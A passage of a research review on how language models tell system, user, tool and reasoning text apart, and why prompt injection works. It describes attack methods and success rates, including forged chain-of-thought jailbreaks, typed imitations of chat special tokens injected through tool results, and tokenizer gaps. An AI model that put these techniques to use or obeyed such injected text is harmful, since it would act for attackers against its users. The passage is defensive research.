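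*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) found a subtler version of the problem in conflicts between system and user instructions. The paper's probe predicted with 97% accuracy which instruction Llama-3.1-8B would follow. A classifier given only the type of conflict and the phrasing of each instruction reached 80%, so the activations added 17 points, rather than the 47 that a comparison with guessing would suggest.

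Three standard ways of fitting the probe also gave nearly unrelated directions, with an average cosine similarity between 0.02 and 0.30 (1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular). When Balp-Straffon and colleagues pushed the activations along the direction that best separated the outcomes, the model followed the system instruction 15.6% of the time, barely more than the 13.2% without a push. Pushing along the average of four other probe directions raised this to 53.0%. These probes predict which instruction wins a conflict rather than a role, and the intervention covered only four conflicts in one model. Still, the result shows that a model may use the information an accurate probe detects even if pushing along that probe's direction has little effect.

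### Intervening on the role direction

Researchers can change an activation h along a role direction d, a vector of length 1, in several ways:

- **Steering** adds a fixed amount α: h + αd.
- **Patching** copies in the value from another input, whose activation is h′: h + (d · h′ − d · h)d.
- **Ablation** removes the component: h − (d · h)d.

Suppose a web page contains a request that sounds like the user's, and the agent obeys it because of the request's value along d. Lowering that value to the level of ordinary tool output should make the agent stop obeying the request, while an equally large change in a random direction should not. A negative result also needs a positive control showing that the same method can change some other behaviour in the same model.

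Leong steered seven models along the difference between system and memory text and found no effect in any of 1,895 trials. This is weak evidence that the models don't use this direction. Leong counted an effect only if the model stopped mentioning the tool's name, which would miss a refusal that named the tool. The push was also small. For Qwen2.5-32B it had size 5, while the two classes were 75 to 278 apart. Leong repeated the test on three models with stricter scoring and again found no effect. On two of them, the push changed the output about as often as a random push did, and on the third it never changed the output. The positive control, which pushed against refusals, had a clear effect on only two of the seven models.

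*CounterSteer* (2026) reports a more informative test, using role probes on two models. On gpt-oss-20b, steering along the user-role direction changed how often injections succeeded. On Qwen3-30B, steering along the user-role direction at the same strength had no effect, but steering along a direction derived from the model's behaviour changed the success rate. The paper calls the role reading a "model-specific correlate". Ye and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b for their experiments linking role scores to successful attacks, so their explanation may well be right for that model but not hold for others.

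Patching changes the perceived role more precisely. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) replaces only the role coordinate of an activation in Qwen with the value from a paired input. The role can be decoded earlier in the network than the point where these patches have a large effect on which tool the model chooses. So the role coordinate can affect behaviour, but changing it doesn't necessarily matter everywhere it can be read. The two inputs in each pair also called for different tools, so the patch may have carried over some information about the task along with the role. In a separate test on attacks, swapping the whole activation had an effect late in the network, but a whole activation contains far more than the role.

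Steering and patching can show that a model uses one role direction, but not whether it also encodes the true role elsewhere. To test that, researchers could ablate the direction and train a new probe on the remaining activations, using text in which every style appears under every tag. If the new probe still identified the true role, a model that obeys user-like text on a web page would be failing to use information it has. Training would then be easier, since it would only need to make the model rely on an existing signal.

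## Writing style and phrasing

Ye and colleagues built their role probes to find out what happens when a message's tag and its style point to different roles. They conclude that style has so much more influence that the tag hardly matters. Their evidence is a token-by-token examination of one conversation, a replication on four models, and an attack that mostly stops working when they remove its style. This is good evidence that style outweighs tags in the models they tested, but weaker evidence that tags hardly matter. It also supports their conclusion much better for a model's reasoning than for users' messages.

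### One conversation under three sets of tags

In the conversation, a beginner asks gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, how to grow tomatoes, and then whether to plant them indoors or outdoors in Austin, Texas. Before each answer, the model writes notes to itself that start with "The user wants" and continue in fragments about what the answer should include. The user's messages are chatty and the answers are tidy lists, so the three kinds of text are easy to tell apart without tags.

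Ye and colleagues ran the same words through the model with the correct tags, with no tags, and with the whole conversation inside a single user message. The table shows how strongly each kind of text registered as its original role.

| Text | Score | Correct tags | No tags | All tagged as user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | CoTness | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| User messages | Userness | 74% | 75% | 82% |
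| Answers | Assistantness | 96% | 92% | 92% |

Removing the tags barely changed the scores, even though the probe had learned only the effect of tags. Ye and colleagues think that writing style pushes the activations in the same direction as the tags do.

In the last column, every token is tagged as user text, but the reasoning kept all its CoTness and its Userness was only 2%. Ye and colleagues conclude that style has a stronger effect than the tag when the two conflict.

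The three versions share more than style, however. The reasoning always comes between a question and an answer, so the model could recognise it by its position. Its meaning also stays the same, and a note about what "the user" wants is unlikely to come from the user. Ye and colleagues use "style" to cover meaning as well as syntax, so their result is about content cues in general.

The high CoTness in the last column could also mean that the model recognises the text as reasoning without mistaking who sent it. People paste chat logs into their messages, and a model that handled one correctly would still need to recognise which parts were reasoning. The 2% Userness doesn't rule out this explanation, because a CoTness of 85% leaves little for the other roles.

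### Four models and 200 conversations

For the replication, Ye and colleagues took 200 conversations from two public collections, OpenAssistant and ToxicChat. They kept the human messages but had each model write its own replies, so the assistant text would be in that model's usual style. They then compared the correctly tagged conversations with versions that put the whole conversation inside a tool message.

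| Model | Userness of user text: correct tags | Userness of user text: tool tags | Assistantness of replies: correct tags | Assistantness of replies: tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 96.8% | 85.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 100.0% | 93.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 92.7% | 90.4% |

The lowest score under tool tags is 75.7%, whereas every score would be near zero if the tags determined the perceived role. Toolness never rose above 19.5%. Ye and colleagues describe the assistant text as even more resistant to false tags than the user text. That is clearly true of Nemotron and Qwen, but in the two gpt-oss models the assistant scores fell about as much as the user scores or more.

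The pattern was similar at every layer. Untagged text often scored between text with correct tags and text with tool tags, which is consistent with each tag shifting the score slightly towards its own role.

The percentages make these nudges look smaller than they are. A logistic probe adds up evidence on a logarithmic scale, where the quantity that matters for this comparison is log(Userness / Toolness). Suppose that the text contributes s to this quantity, that a user tag adds t, and that a tool tag subtracts t. For user text in Qwen3-30B-A3B, Toolness was 4.1% under user tags and 19.5% under tool tags. This gives

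s + t = log(83.6 / 4.1) ≈ 3.0

s − t = log(75.7 / 19.5) ≈ 1.4

so s ≈ 2.2 and t ≈ 0.8, and the text counts for between two and three times as much as the tag. The same calculation gives a ratio of about five for gpt-oss-120b, about three for Nemotron, and less than two for gpt-oss-20b, the model in the gardening example. These ratios are rough, because the published scores are averages over many tokens. Still, they suggest that the tags have a real effect and that the text usually has a larger one.

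In *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection*, the security writer Schneier (2026) describes the finding as models learning to recognise the style of each role's text "and not just the tags". His description fits the four-model results better than Ye and colleagues' own remark that the tag is ignored, which they made about the gardening conversation.

### An attack with its style removed

Ye and colleagues tested whether style affects what a model does, which probe scores alone can't show. They used an attack they call CoT Forgery, which adds invented reasoning to a harmful request, all within an ordinary user message. Another language model writes the reasoning, imitating the target model's reasoning style and giving a justification for complying. On StrongREJECT, a standard set of 313 harmful requests, six OpenAI models complied with at most 4% of the plain requests. With the forged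 reasoning added, they complied with about 61% on average. The gpt-oss models and o4-mini exceeded 80%, while the three GPT-5 models ranged from 17% to 52%.

Ye and colleagues then had the writing model reword each passage in more normal language without changing the content. Average compliance fell to 10%, with a large drop in every model. On gpt-oss-20b, the CoTness of the passages fell from 79% to 29% and their Userness rose from 3% to 63%. With the reasoning style gone, the probe mostly classified the passages correctly, as user text.

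Before the rewriting, the forged passages had a higher CoTness than the model's real reasoning, which averaged 68%. Ye and colleagues think this is because the forgeries exaggerate the style and use its typical markers more often. CoTness was also low at the start of a forged passage and rose as the model read further. The content rule in Edelman and colleagues' toy network could produce a similar rise, since it averages the evidence from nearby tokens.

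The final version of Ye and colleagues' paper, from the ICML 2026 conference, adds an experiment on gpt-oss-20b that changes one feature of the style at a time.

| Change to the forged reasoning | CoTness | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 61% |
| Replace "we" and "us" | 75% | 58% |
| Replace the most typical phrase, "The user" | 65% | 42% |
| Replace the five most typical phrases | 60% | 42% |
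| Turn fragments into standard prose | 42% | 26% |
| Full rewriting | 20% | 10% |

Sentence structure mattered most. Rewriting the clipped fragments as ordinary prose cut the success rate by more than half. Replacing just the phrase "The user" cut it by 19 points, and replacing four more phrases reduced it no further. People rarely call themselves "the user", so the phrase is reasonable evidence about who is writing as well as a habit of style.

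Even a missing space can affect CoTness. In this model's format, reasoning starts directly after a tag, so an opening "The" has no space before it and is a different token from "The" in the middle of a line. Ye and colleagues found that the token without a space strongly raised CoTness by itself, while the one with a space did not. This cue is somewhere between content and structure, since anyone can type it, but it became typical of reasoning because of where the tag sits.

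The table's ranking of the changes is probably more reliable than the exact size of each effect. The table's success rates for no rewriting and full rewriting match the averages over all six models, even though gpt-oss-20b alone exceeded 80% in the main experiment. The table also gives a CoTness of 20% after full rewriting, while the paper's main text gives 29%.

### What else the rewriting changed

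The rewriting leaves the harmful request and the user tag unchanged, so neither can explain the drop in compliance. The drop is also unlikely to come from a less persuasive argument, because argument quality made little difference. When Ye and colleagues based the forged reasoning on absurd grounds, such as the user's clothes or the time of day, the attack succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible grounds.

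Other differences are harder to rule out. The writing model was told to use less repetition, fewer unusual terms and more normal syntax, so the new version might state fewer times that the request is allowed, or drop policy terms that the models learned to act on in safety training. Either change could weaken the attack without affecting who seems to be speaking.

Mogford, a professional red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to test them), examined this problem further in a post on the discussion site LessWrong. Mogford repeated the main experiments on gpt-oss-20b with one consumer graphics card and 16 harmful requests, and got results in the same direction. But about 95% of the difference between the activations for the original and rewritten passages lay outside the directions that the role probe reads. When Mogford compared only passages in the same style, the probe also no longer predicted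 which attacks would succeed.

The 95% figure is not very surprising, because two passages with different wording will differ in many ways unrelated to compliance. The loss of prediction is more of a problem for Ye and colleagues. If the perceived role drives compliance, differences in CoTness should also predict compliance among passages in the same style. But 16 requests provide little variation to predict, so this is a reason to doubt their explanation but doesn't refute it.

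Mogford also tried changing the activations directly. Replacing the original passage's activations with the rewritten passage's reduced the success rate from 75% to 25%, but a random change of the same size reduced it just as much. Steering along the role direction had little effect, but the positive control, a direction chosen specifically to control compliance, also had little effect. Mogford concludes that the causal claim remains unresolved.

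Charles Ye, who posts as charlescye, replied that rewriting does change many things at once, which makes a confound harder to rule out. Ye considers a different experiment cleaner. It keeps an injected command fixed and varies only the text around it. Another commenter on Mogford's post said that rewriting had also introduced confounds in their own study.

The behavioural result holds despite these problems. Two passages that make the same case to a human reader can affect a model very differently, and something about the wording must be responsible. It is less certain that the wording works by changing the perceived role.

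### Why users are harder to imitate

The style of reasoning was unusually easy to copy. In their write-up, Ye and colleagues describe the reasoning of OpenAI's models in late 2025 as terse, with particular words and a lot of discussion about safety, probably because of how the company trained them. They also note that gpt-oss-20b separates all the roles especially well, and that a linear probe can pick out reasoning less often in other models. All of the CoTness results above come from gpt-oss-20b, and the replication on four models covers only user and assistant text. The claim that style overrides the tags on reasoning has therefore been tested on models' internals much less widely than one might assume from the attack results.

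Users have no single way of writing, so there is no obvious "user style" to add to a command or remove from it. But Ye and colleagues found that praising the assistant's work makes a command register as more user-like. Swearing does too, especially if the real user swore earlier in the conversation, which suggests that a model may compare a passage with that particular user's writing as well as with how users write in general.

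In a more realistic test, Ye and colleagues hid commands in web pages that an agent fetched with a tool. Across 100 attacks, the commands averaged 51% Userness and 33% Toolness, compared with 76% to 88% Userness for user text when whole conversations sat inside tool tags. One likely reason for the lower Userness is that page text surrounded each command, whereas the conversations were entirely chat. Forged reasoning on the same pages averaged 84% CoTness, so the setting weakened that imitation much less.

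An average of 51% could mean that most of the commands were ambiguous, or that the model clearly misperceived about half of them. In either case, the tool tag and the surrounding page seem to have some effect on how the model perceives the commands. Ye and colleagues also probed only models with 20 to 120 billion parameters and leave larger ones to future work.

Other experiments have found that the source of a text has effects that its presentation doesn't explain. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) studies whether a model's written reasoning reflects what influenced its answer. The models received information about a user's preferences either in a user message or as the result of a tool call. Tool results tend to look more structured than user messages, so the paper also tested a user message with the same text and a similarly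 structured appearance. Across 14 models, the difference in register alone could not explain the gap between the two sources. Something else about the tool channel must therefore have mattered, but the comparison doesn't show what, because the role tags, other formatting and the presence of a preceding tool call all changed together.

*Readable Before Actionable* shows that models can represent something about a command's role beyond its formatting. Probes on model activations distinguished commands that served as instructions from the same commands presented as data. The test reversed the link between format and role that had held in training, so the probes could not succeed by relying on formatting such as quotation marks. Scores still reached 0.924, where 0.5 is chance. All of this text was in user messages, so the result does not measure how well models use role tags.

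### Newer models that resist imitated reasoning

Forged reasoning works less well on newer models. In June 2026, Ye and colleagues wrote that the leading closed models could mostly resist it. They think these models have learned to distrust their own reasoning (for example, by judging that "this doesn't sound like my thinking") rather than to perceive roles correctly. If they are right, the models still identify reasoning by its style but have become stricter, so a closer imitation might succeed.

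This kind of defence also has drawbacks. Ye and colleagues argue that a model which can't identify its reasoning by source has to treat all text that looks like reasoning, including its own, as suspect. It then uses capacity to recheck conclusions it has already reached. It may also stop acting on those conclusions reliably, which would make it harder for a human monitor to predict its behaviour from its written reasoning. charlescye suspects that heavy adversarial training causes the distrust. The evidence offered is the anecdotal observation that models which detect tampering with their earlier output also seem to resist prompt injection well.

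The explanation is plausible, but a model that had learned to use the tags would also resist forged reasoning. Outsiders can't run role probes on closed models because they can't access the activations. A better test would be to copy a model's genuine reasoning word for word into a user message. The model should accept this text as its own only if it relies on style rather than tags. Models may well differ, since Edelman and colleagues found that some resist misleading content.

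## Special tokens and typed imitations of them

A model that resists misleading content must be using some other evidence, probably the structure around each message. It can safely rely on that structure only if it can tell real special tokens from typed imitations. Edelman and colleagues studied whether models can do this by asking them directly who had sent a passage and by checking whether imitations could take control of an agent.

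### The "Who Said What" test

In the test, Edelman and colleagues give the model a prewritten conversation and pick a snippet of a few tokens that appears in it exactly once. In a final user message, they ask whether the message containing the snippet was a tool result. They then compare the model's logits (the raw scores behind its probabilities) for "Yes" and "No" and check whether the higher-scoring answer is correct.

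One version of the test uses misleading content without any fake structure. It puts the text of several consecutive messages from a real agent conversation inside a single message. For example, one tool message might contain the museum's web page, the assistant's answer about Mondays and the user's next question. The snippet comes from the middle, from text that originally had a different sender, so its content suggests a different source from the one the real tags indicate.

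The other version uses fake structure without misleading content. Every message contains random web text, so the wording doesn't indicate who sent it. Edelman and colleagues surround some of this text with typed imitations of special tokens and role names. They try several styles of imitation and report the most effective one for each model.

Gemini 3.6 Flash was hardly ever misled by content but failed when the structure was fake, while GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content than with fake structure. Qwen3.5-27B, the model from the fine-tuning experiment, got every case of both kinds wrong. According to the paper's introduction, all the models were often fooled by both, which doesn't fit the result for Gemini. Still, few models, if any, seem to rely on the real special tokens alone.

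The Gemini result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models in general identify roles by style, because a model that did so would fail the first version of the test. Gemini 3.6 Flash behaves more like the any-start rule, which uses role names but accepts imitation markers.

The comparison between the two versions is somewhat uneven because only the fake-structure score is the best of several attempts. This makes models look more dependent on structure than they may be. GPT-5.4 shows the opposite pattern despite this bias, so its result is the more convincing of the two.

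Edelman and colleagues found that the results also change with the exact wording of the question. One possible reason is that the question is ambiguous. Someone asked about a quotation in a newspaper might name the speaker or the newspaper, and a model might similarly answer for the snippet rather than the message around it. Edelman and colleagues caution against reading too much into the apparent trade-off between the two weaknesses across models, and they don't claim that any model uses the same mixture of cues in every context.

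### Imitations that take control of an agent

In the agent tests, the injected text both contains typed markers and reads like a real conversation with the user. It arrives in a tool result, which the software encodes so that the markers can't become special tokens.

For the first test, Edelman and colleagues drew more than a hundred random pairs of AgentDojo's workspace tasks for each model. Each pair has an ordinary task and a malicious one. In the control condition, the user asks for the ordinary task and then, once the model has finished it, for the malicious one. In the injection condition, the user asks only for the ordinary task, and the malicious request arrives in a tool result.

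| Model | Carried out when the user asks | Carried out when injected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 103.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 92.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63.1% |

Claude Opus 5 had a much lower raw injection rate than Claude Sonnet 5, but it seemed to distinguish less between its user and injected text. Opus 5 carried out few of the malicious tasks for anyone, and was about as likely to carry them out when they were injected as when its user requested them. Sonnet 5 was more willing to do the tasks in general, but about a third less likely to do them when they were injected. The ratio is therefore the better measure of whether a model distinguishes its user from a web page. The raw rate still matters to users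 because it measures how often an agent carries out injected tasks, such as forwarding their email.

A ratio above 100% would mean that the model obeys attackers more readily than users. Edelman and colleagues doubt that Opus 5 does this, because 100% is within the margin of error. A ratio near 100% also doesn't show whether the model mistook the source of the text or knowingly obeyed a tool result.

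This test leaves out a protection that AgentDojo normally provides. By default, AgentDojo writes tool results in YAML, a data format that escapes certain characters (replaces them with codes), so injected text looks less like a separate message. With this protection in place, the attack on GPT-5.4 still succeeded 86.6% as often as the user's own request, but the attack on Opus 5 didn't work. When Edelman and colleagues switched to JSON, another data format, and escaped line breaks and quotation marks, the ratios were 82.6% for GPT-5.4 and 83.6% for Opus 5. How much escaping helps therefore depends on details of the format that have little to do with who wrote the text.

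The second test draws the user's task and the attacker's task from the same pool, so the attacker's request is no more suspicious than the user's. The pool has 24 tasks across bank accounts, documents, calendars, email and climate control. Each requires the model to read something with one tool and then act on it with another, such as checking an email and adding a meeting to a calendar. No two tasks in a setting require the same action, so the model's next tool call shows whose request it followed.

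Without an injection, every model chose the right action more than 95% of the time. With an injection, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 carried out the attacker's task every time, Claude Sonnet 5 did so 98.8% of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash 98.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 72.5%.

The two tests rank the models differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most resistant in the simple test but had a ratio of 96.3% on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.8 failed the simple test completely but was the most resistant on AgentDojo by ratio. Neither model seems to read real tags consistently.

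### The same characters as different tokens

*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) showed that injections are more effective when they imitate a chat format, even against closed models whose formats are unknown. Depending on the tokenizer, the imitation can reach the model as real special tokens or as ordinary text. Measuring how much real special tokens add to the effect therefore requires an experiment that keeps the characters the same and changes only the tokens.

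Real and typed markers begin to differ at the model's first operation, which replaces each token number with a learned vector. A real marker has its own vector, which the model processed at genuine message boundaries throughout its chat training. The model learned the vectors for the pieces of a typed marker from all kinds of text.

In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) compared the two encodings on four families of open-weight models. They took their test cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark in which a simulated tool response contains an injected instruction. They placed the instruction inside a forged system message and counted the attack as successful if the model called the attacker's tool.

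Typed markers take up more tokens than real ones, which could affect the result by itself. The control therefore keeps the real markers but splits ordinary words elsewhere in the tool response into unusual pieces until the token counts match. The table shows success rates for injections that asked for a harmful action, with 400 cases per model. The last column shows results when ordinary words, rather than markers, name the roles.

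| Model | Real special tokens, equal length | Typed markers | Plain-word labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% |

On three of the four models, using the real tokens made a difference of about 60 points. For injections that tried to steal data, the difference was 39 to 66 points on the same three models, with no measurable difference on Qwen3-8B. Splitting ordinary words into more tokens had almost no effect, so the extra tokens can't explain the gap. Style and meaning can't explain it either, because the characters were identical. This is strong evidence against the view that tags hardly matter, at least for these models.

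Making a typed marker more like the real one also had opposite effects on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3-8B, the success rate was 20% for plain words, 40% for a misspelled marker and 75% for the correct spelling. On Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 52%, 46% and 40%, respectively.

In an earlier experiment on Qwen3-8B, Deng and colleagues split the markers into single characters and found no effect. The probability of the attacker's tool call fell only from 100.00% to 99.99%. Zhan and colleagues reproduced that result but found that the same change lowered the attacker's actual success rate by 54 percentage points. Deng and colleagues had measured a probability that was already almost at its maximum, so it had little room to show a difference.

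### What the model recognises in a real marker

Zhan and colleagues then left every token in place and changed only the vector at each marker's position. On Llama-3.1-8B, the attack succeeded 98.2% of the time with the marker's own vector, 96.1% with the vector of an unrelated special token, and 98.4% with the vector of the nearest ordinary token. It succeeded only 58.4% of the time with the average of the vectors for the typed marker's pieces. On Qwen3-8B, the unrelated special token's vector also worked, but the nearest ordinary token's vector did no better than typed markers.

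So Llama appears to respond to vectors of a certain kind rather than to one particular token, and the vectors of some ordinary tokens are close enough. A model can therefore give real markers a lot of weight without following the real-start rule, which would reject every ordinary token however close its vector was.

This preference for real markers seems to come from chat training. Zhan and colleagues compared three models with their versions from before instruction tuning, measuring how strongly each favoured the attacker's tool over the user's. Real markers made all three tuned models favour the attacker's tool more, though by widely varying amounts. Of the earlier versions, two favoured it less when the markers were real, and the third did not favour it more.

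Reasoning can partly make up for a missing special token. When Qwen3-8B answered without reasoning first, the success rate of typed markers fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, while real ones worked slightly better. Zhan and colleagues conclude that a real marker acts directly, whereas the model has to infer from the text that typed characters mean a new message. Most of the drop came from cases where the model called no tool at all, so it isn't evidence that the model correctly identified the source.

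In many deployments, typed markers still turn into real ones. *Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) examined 256 widely downloaded chat tokenizers, all of which converted at least one typed marker into the real token by default. With the usual protective option switched on, 56.6% still did. The option covers only tokens that a model's configuration declares special, and many configurations leave out the markers around tool calls and tool results. Zhan and colleagues found the same gap in 33 of 67 distinct configurations.

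### Why the findings seem to disagree

Edelman and colleagues report that typed imitations work nearly as well as a real user's request on several leading models. Zhan and colleagues report that imitations lose most of the effect of real special tokens on three families of open models. These findings are compatible because they compare imitations with different things. An imitation could be much weaker than a real special token and still be dangerous. Even so, the 11% success rate on GLM-4.5 is far below the near-total success in the simple agent test.

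Edelman and colleagues suggest that the attack works when implemented correctly. Zhan and colleagues' data partly support this. They tried more than a hundred alternative spellings per model, none containing a special token, and used separate cases to choose the best one. The attack with that spelling came within 1.6 to 12.2 points of the attack with real markers. On three of the four models, the best spelling used ordinary tokens with vectors close to the real marker's, so it worked because it looked similar to the model rather than to a human reader.

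The rest of the injected text also matters. Zhan and colleagues tried putting a short forged assistant reply before a forged user message. On Qwen3-8B, real and typed markers then both succeeded about 94% of the time, but on Llama-3.1-8B their success rates still differed by 55 percentage points. Edelman and colleagues also imitate a longer exchange, which may help on some models and not on others.

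In a third measurement, Yang and colleagues varied the system message. They gave the model a user message containing some text that ended with an injected instruction to print a fixed string. The model's actual task was to classify the text or answer a question about it. The instruction was preceded by no marker, typed markers, or real ones. The system message either gave only the task or also warned the model to treat the user message as data.

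| Model | Task only: none | Task only: typed | Task only: real | Warning: none | Warning: typed | Warning: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 57.8% | 99.0% | 99.7% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.2% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 3.7% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 3.0% | 67.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 99.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.9% | 98.0% | 100.0% | 65.2% | 41.2% | 45.9% |
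| gpt-oss-20b | 98.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.3% | 100.0% | 98.3% |

Without the warning, typed markers added 30.4 points on average, and replacing them with real tokens added only 7.1 more. Most of the 7.1 came from Ministral. On the other models, typed markers already succeeded at least 98% of the time, so this comparison has the same ceiling problem as Deng and colleagues' experiment. With the warning, replacing typed markers with real tokens added 48 points on Llama and 76 on Ministral.

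Llama-3.1-8B therefore barely distinguishes real markers from typed ones in one setting but does so sharply in another. A plausible explanation is that a real marker matters most when the surrounding text has little authority. A model already has some reason to follow an instruction in a user message, so the marker adds little. When a warning removes that authority, or the text is in a tool result as in Zhan and colleagues' test, the model needs a stronger sign that the speaker has changed.

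The same explanation might account for why real markers had opposite effects in two tests of forged system messages on Llama. They raised the success rate from 40% to 98% in Zhan and colleagues' test, but lowered it from 91% to 26% in Yang and colleagues' test without the warning. In the first test, the real markers move the instruction out of a tool result. In the second, they move it out of a user message that the model was already inclined to follow. But the two tests also measure success differently, and neither was designed to test this explanation.

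The table also shows that real tokens gave the attacker no advantage in either condition on gpt-oss-20b, the model that Ye and colleagues studied most. This is consistent with their view that tags have little influence, but the model already obeyed the instruction at least 98% of the time without any marker, which left almost no room for a marker to increase that rate.

Some differences between the findings may come from the models tested. Zhan and colleagues used open-weight models because they needed to control the tokens, while Edelman and colleagues ran their agent tests on closed models, where outsiders can't make the same comparison. Model size alone probably doesn't explain the differences, since the gap was larger on Qwen3-32B (18 points) than on Qwen3-8B (8 points). Repeating Edelman and colleagues' agent tests on open models, with real and typed markers in otherwise identical injections,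 would be more informative than either study alone.

### Which part of a tag a model reads

A role tag contains a boundary marker, a role name and sometimes other formatting, and a model may use only some of these. When Zhan and colleagues changed the role name in their forged message from "system" to "user", the advantage of real markers changed by at most 3 points on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, so these two models seem to respond mainly to the boundary marker. On GLM-4.5 the advantage fell from 59 to 34 points, because the typed version of a user message worked much better than the typed version of a system message.

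Even without an attack, models can fail to use genuine tags. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the same neutral text in a real assistant, user or system message and asked 25 open-weight models who had written it. The tag and its accompanying formatting were the only evidence. Only seven models answered "you" clearly more often for the assistant message than for the others.

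One of the seven, Qwen3.8-27B, depended on the empty reasoning block that its template puts before the assistant's messages, rather than on the role name. When Li and colleagues removed the block but kept the role name, the probability of "you" for assistant messages fell from 0.79 to 0.10. The model did better when it could reason before answering, getting 63% of these messages right without the block. The two gpt-oss models kept most of their ability when Li and colleagues hid their templates' extra tokens.

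Tags can also affect whether a model points out an error. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, planted a wrong intermediate result in a model's reasoning and asked the model to check its work. Models often failed to point out the error. They generally rejected it explicitly more often when the same characters also appeared in a user message, a tool result or a block labelled "memory" in a system message. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these placements significantly increased the rate of explicit rejection.

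Chen and colleagues tested several wrappers on Qwen2.5-72B with 30 arithmetic problems to separate the effect of the role from that of a boundary alone. The model rejected the error in 16.7% of cases with no repeated copy, 33.3% with the copy in square brackets, and 40.0% with the copy between typed tags that named no role. With the memory block in a real system message, the rate was 70.0%. Ordinary typed punctuation therefore produced almost half of the increase. The last step changed the wrapper's name as well as the role. A nonsense name in the same system message produced a lower rate than "memory", so some of the remaining 30 points probably come from the meaning of that word.

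## Position, message boundaries and source labels

The system message usually comes first, followed by the user's question and then any tool results. A model could therefore learn to treat early text as the developer's without reading the tags, and in most conversations it would behave like a model that does read them. A model might also rely on source labels, such as the line "Operator policy" above a passage, although anyone can type one.

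### Distance from the start of the input

While fixing their model's use of task type as a stand-in for role, Wang and colleagues discovered that it also relied on position. They had fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on about 2,300 examples in which the system message set a task, such as classifying a question, and the user message could be read either as material for that task or as a separate request. The model was supposed to treat user text only as material, but its output barely changed when the researchers swapped the contents of the two messages. Adding swapped examples to the training data made the model much more resistant to attacks.

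The retrained model seemed to separate the roles well. In one test, the system message instructed the model to check whether the user's text contained a certain password, and the user's text was designed to make the model start its reply with an unrelated word. The model resisted every time. Wang and colleagues then put harmless general sentences before the password instruction, inside the same system message. Accuracy fell from 100% to below 50% with the first insertions and kept falling slowly as they added more. In a related test, where the user's text was designed to extract the system message, similar sentences did much less damage when they came after the instruction.

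Extra sentences add meaning as well as distance, so Wang and colleagues also tried two changes that add only distance. In one, they inserted empty tokens, such as line breaks, before the instruction. In the other, they changed only the position IDs, the numbers a transformer uses to represent each token's position. In both tests, the model gradually stopped treating the password task as an instruction as the distance grew. The position ID test isolates distance better because it left the text unchanged.

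Wang and colleagues think the model gave special status to the tokens nearest the start and treated all later text alike, whatever its role. When general sentences came first, the password instruction had no more authority than the user's text. The model could learn this rule because the task instruction always came first in the training data, so its position identified it as well as its tag did. Wang and colleagues also suspect that pretrained models are much better at marking the first tokens than at using delimiters, which are rare in pretraining text. Leaving a numerical gap between the position IDs of system and user text helped more than training the delimiters' vectors, which helped only a little.

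The model was small, with narrow fine-tuning on short prompts. The result shows that training can produce the shortcut, but not how common the shortcut is in commercial models.

Ye and colleagues found a related pattern in gpt-oss-20b without such fine-tuning. They took 200 conversations, removed the tags, shuffled the turns and inserted the model's standard system message, correctly tagged, at token 100. The untagged text at the start scored close to 100% Systemness, even though it could come from any turn of the conversation. Systemness then fell almost steadily with position. The real system message scored about 5%, much like the untagged text just before it. The probe's training data had equalised position across roles, so the probe can't have learned this pattern from that data.

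Earlier work had found that system prompts lose priority as they get longer, and Ye and colleagues offer their result as an explanation. If Systemness fades with distance, the model no longer recognizes the later parts of a long prompt as system text. This is plausible, but the test input was very unusual because the gpt-oss format opens with a system message. Training would rarely, if ever, have included one after 100 tokens of untagged text. Ye and colleagues also tested only one model, and they note that training on system prompts varies a lot between models.

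### Five sources that disagree

When a model obeys a system message over a web page, it could be responding to the message's position, its role tag or its wording. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) introduces the WhoWins benchmark to separate these effects. It has 1,080 scenarios, each with a task and up to five short, conflicting instructions, such as different places to save a file. The instructions come from the operator's policy, a repository's configuration file, the user, a tool result and a note that the agent saved in an earlier session. The wording of an instruction stays fixed while its position, role and label change. Each source gives each option about equally often, so a model's preference for a particular answer doesn't favour any source.

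Laddha and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models from three families, Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss, with 0.6 to 122 billion parameters. They ran the Qwen models with and without reasoning, which made 26 configurations, and collected 1,887,356 replies. A program determined which instruction each reply followed. Unless noted otherwise, the percentages below exclude replies that followed none of the instructions or more than one.

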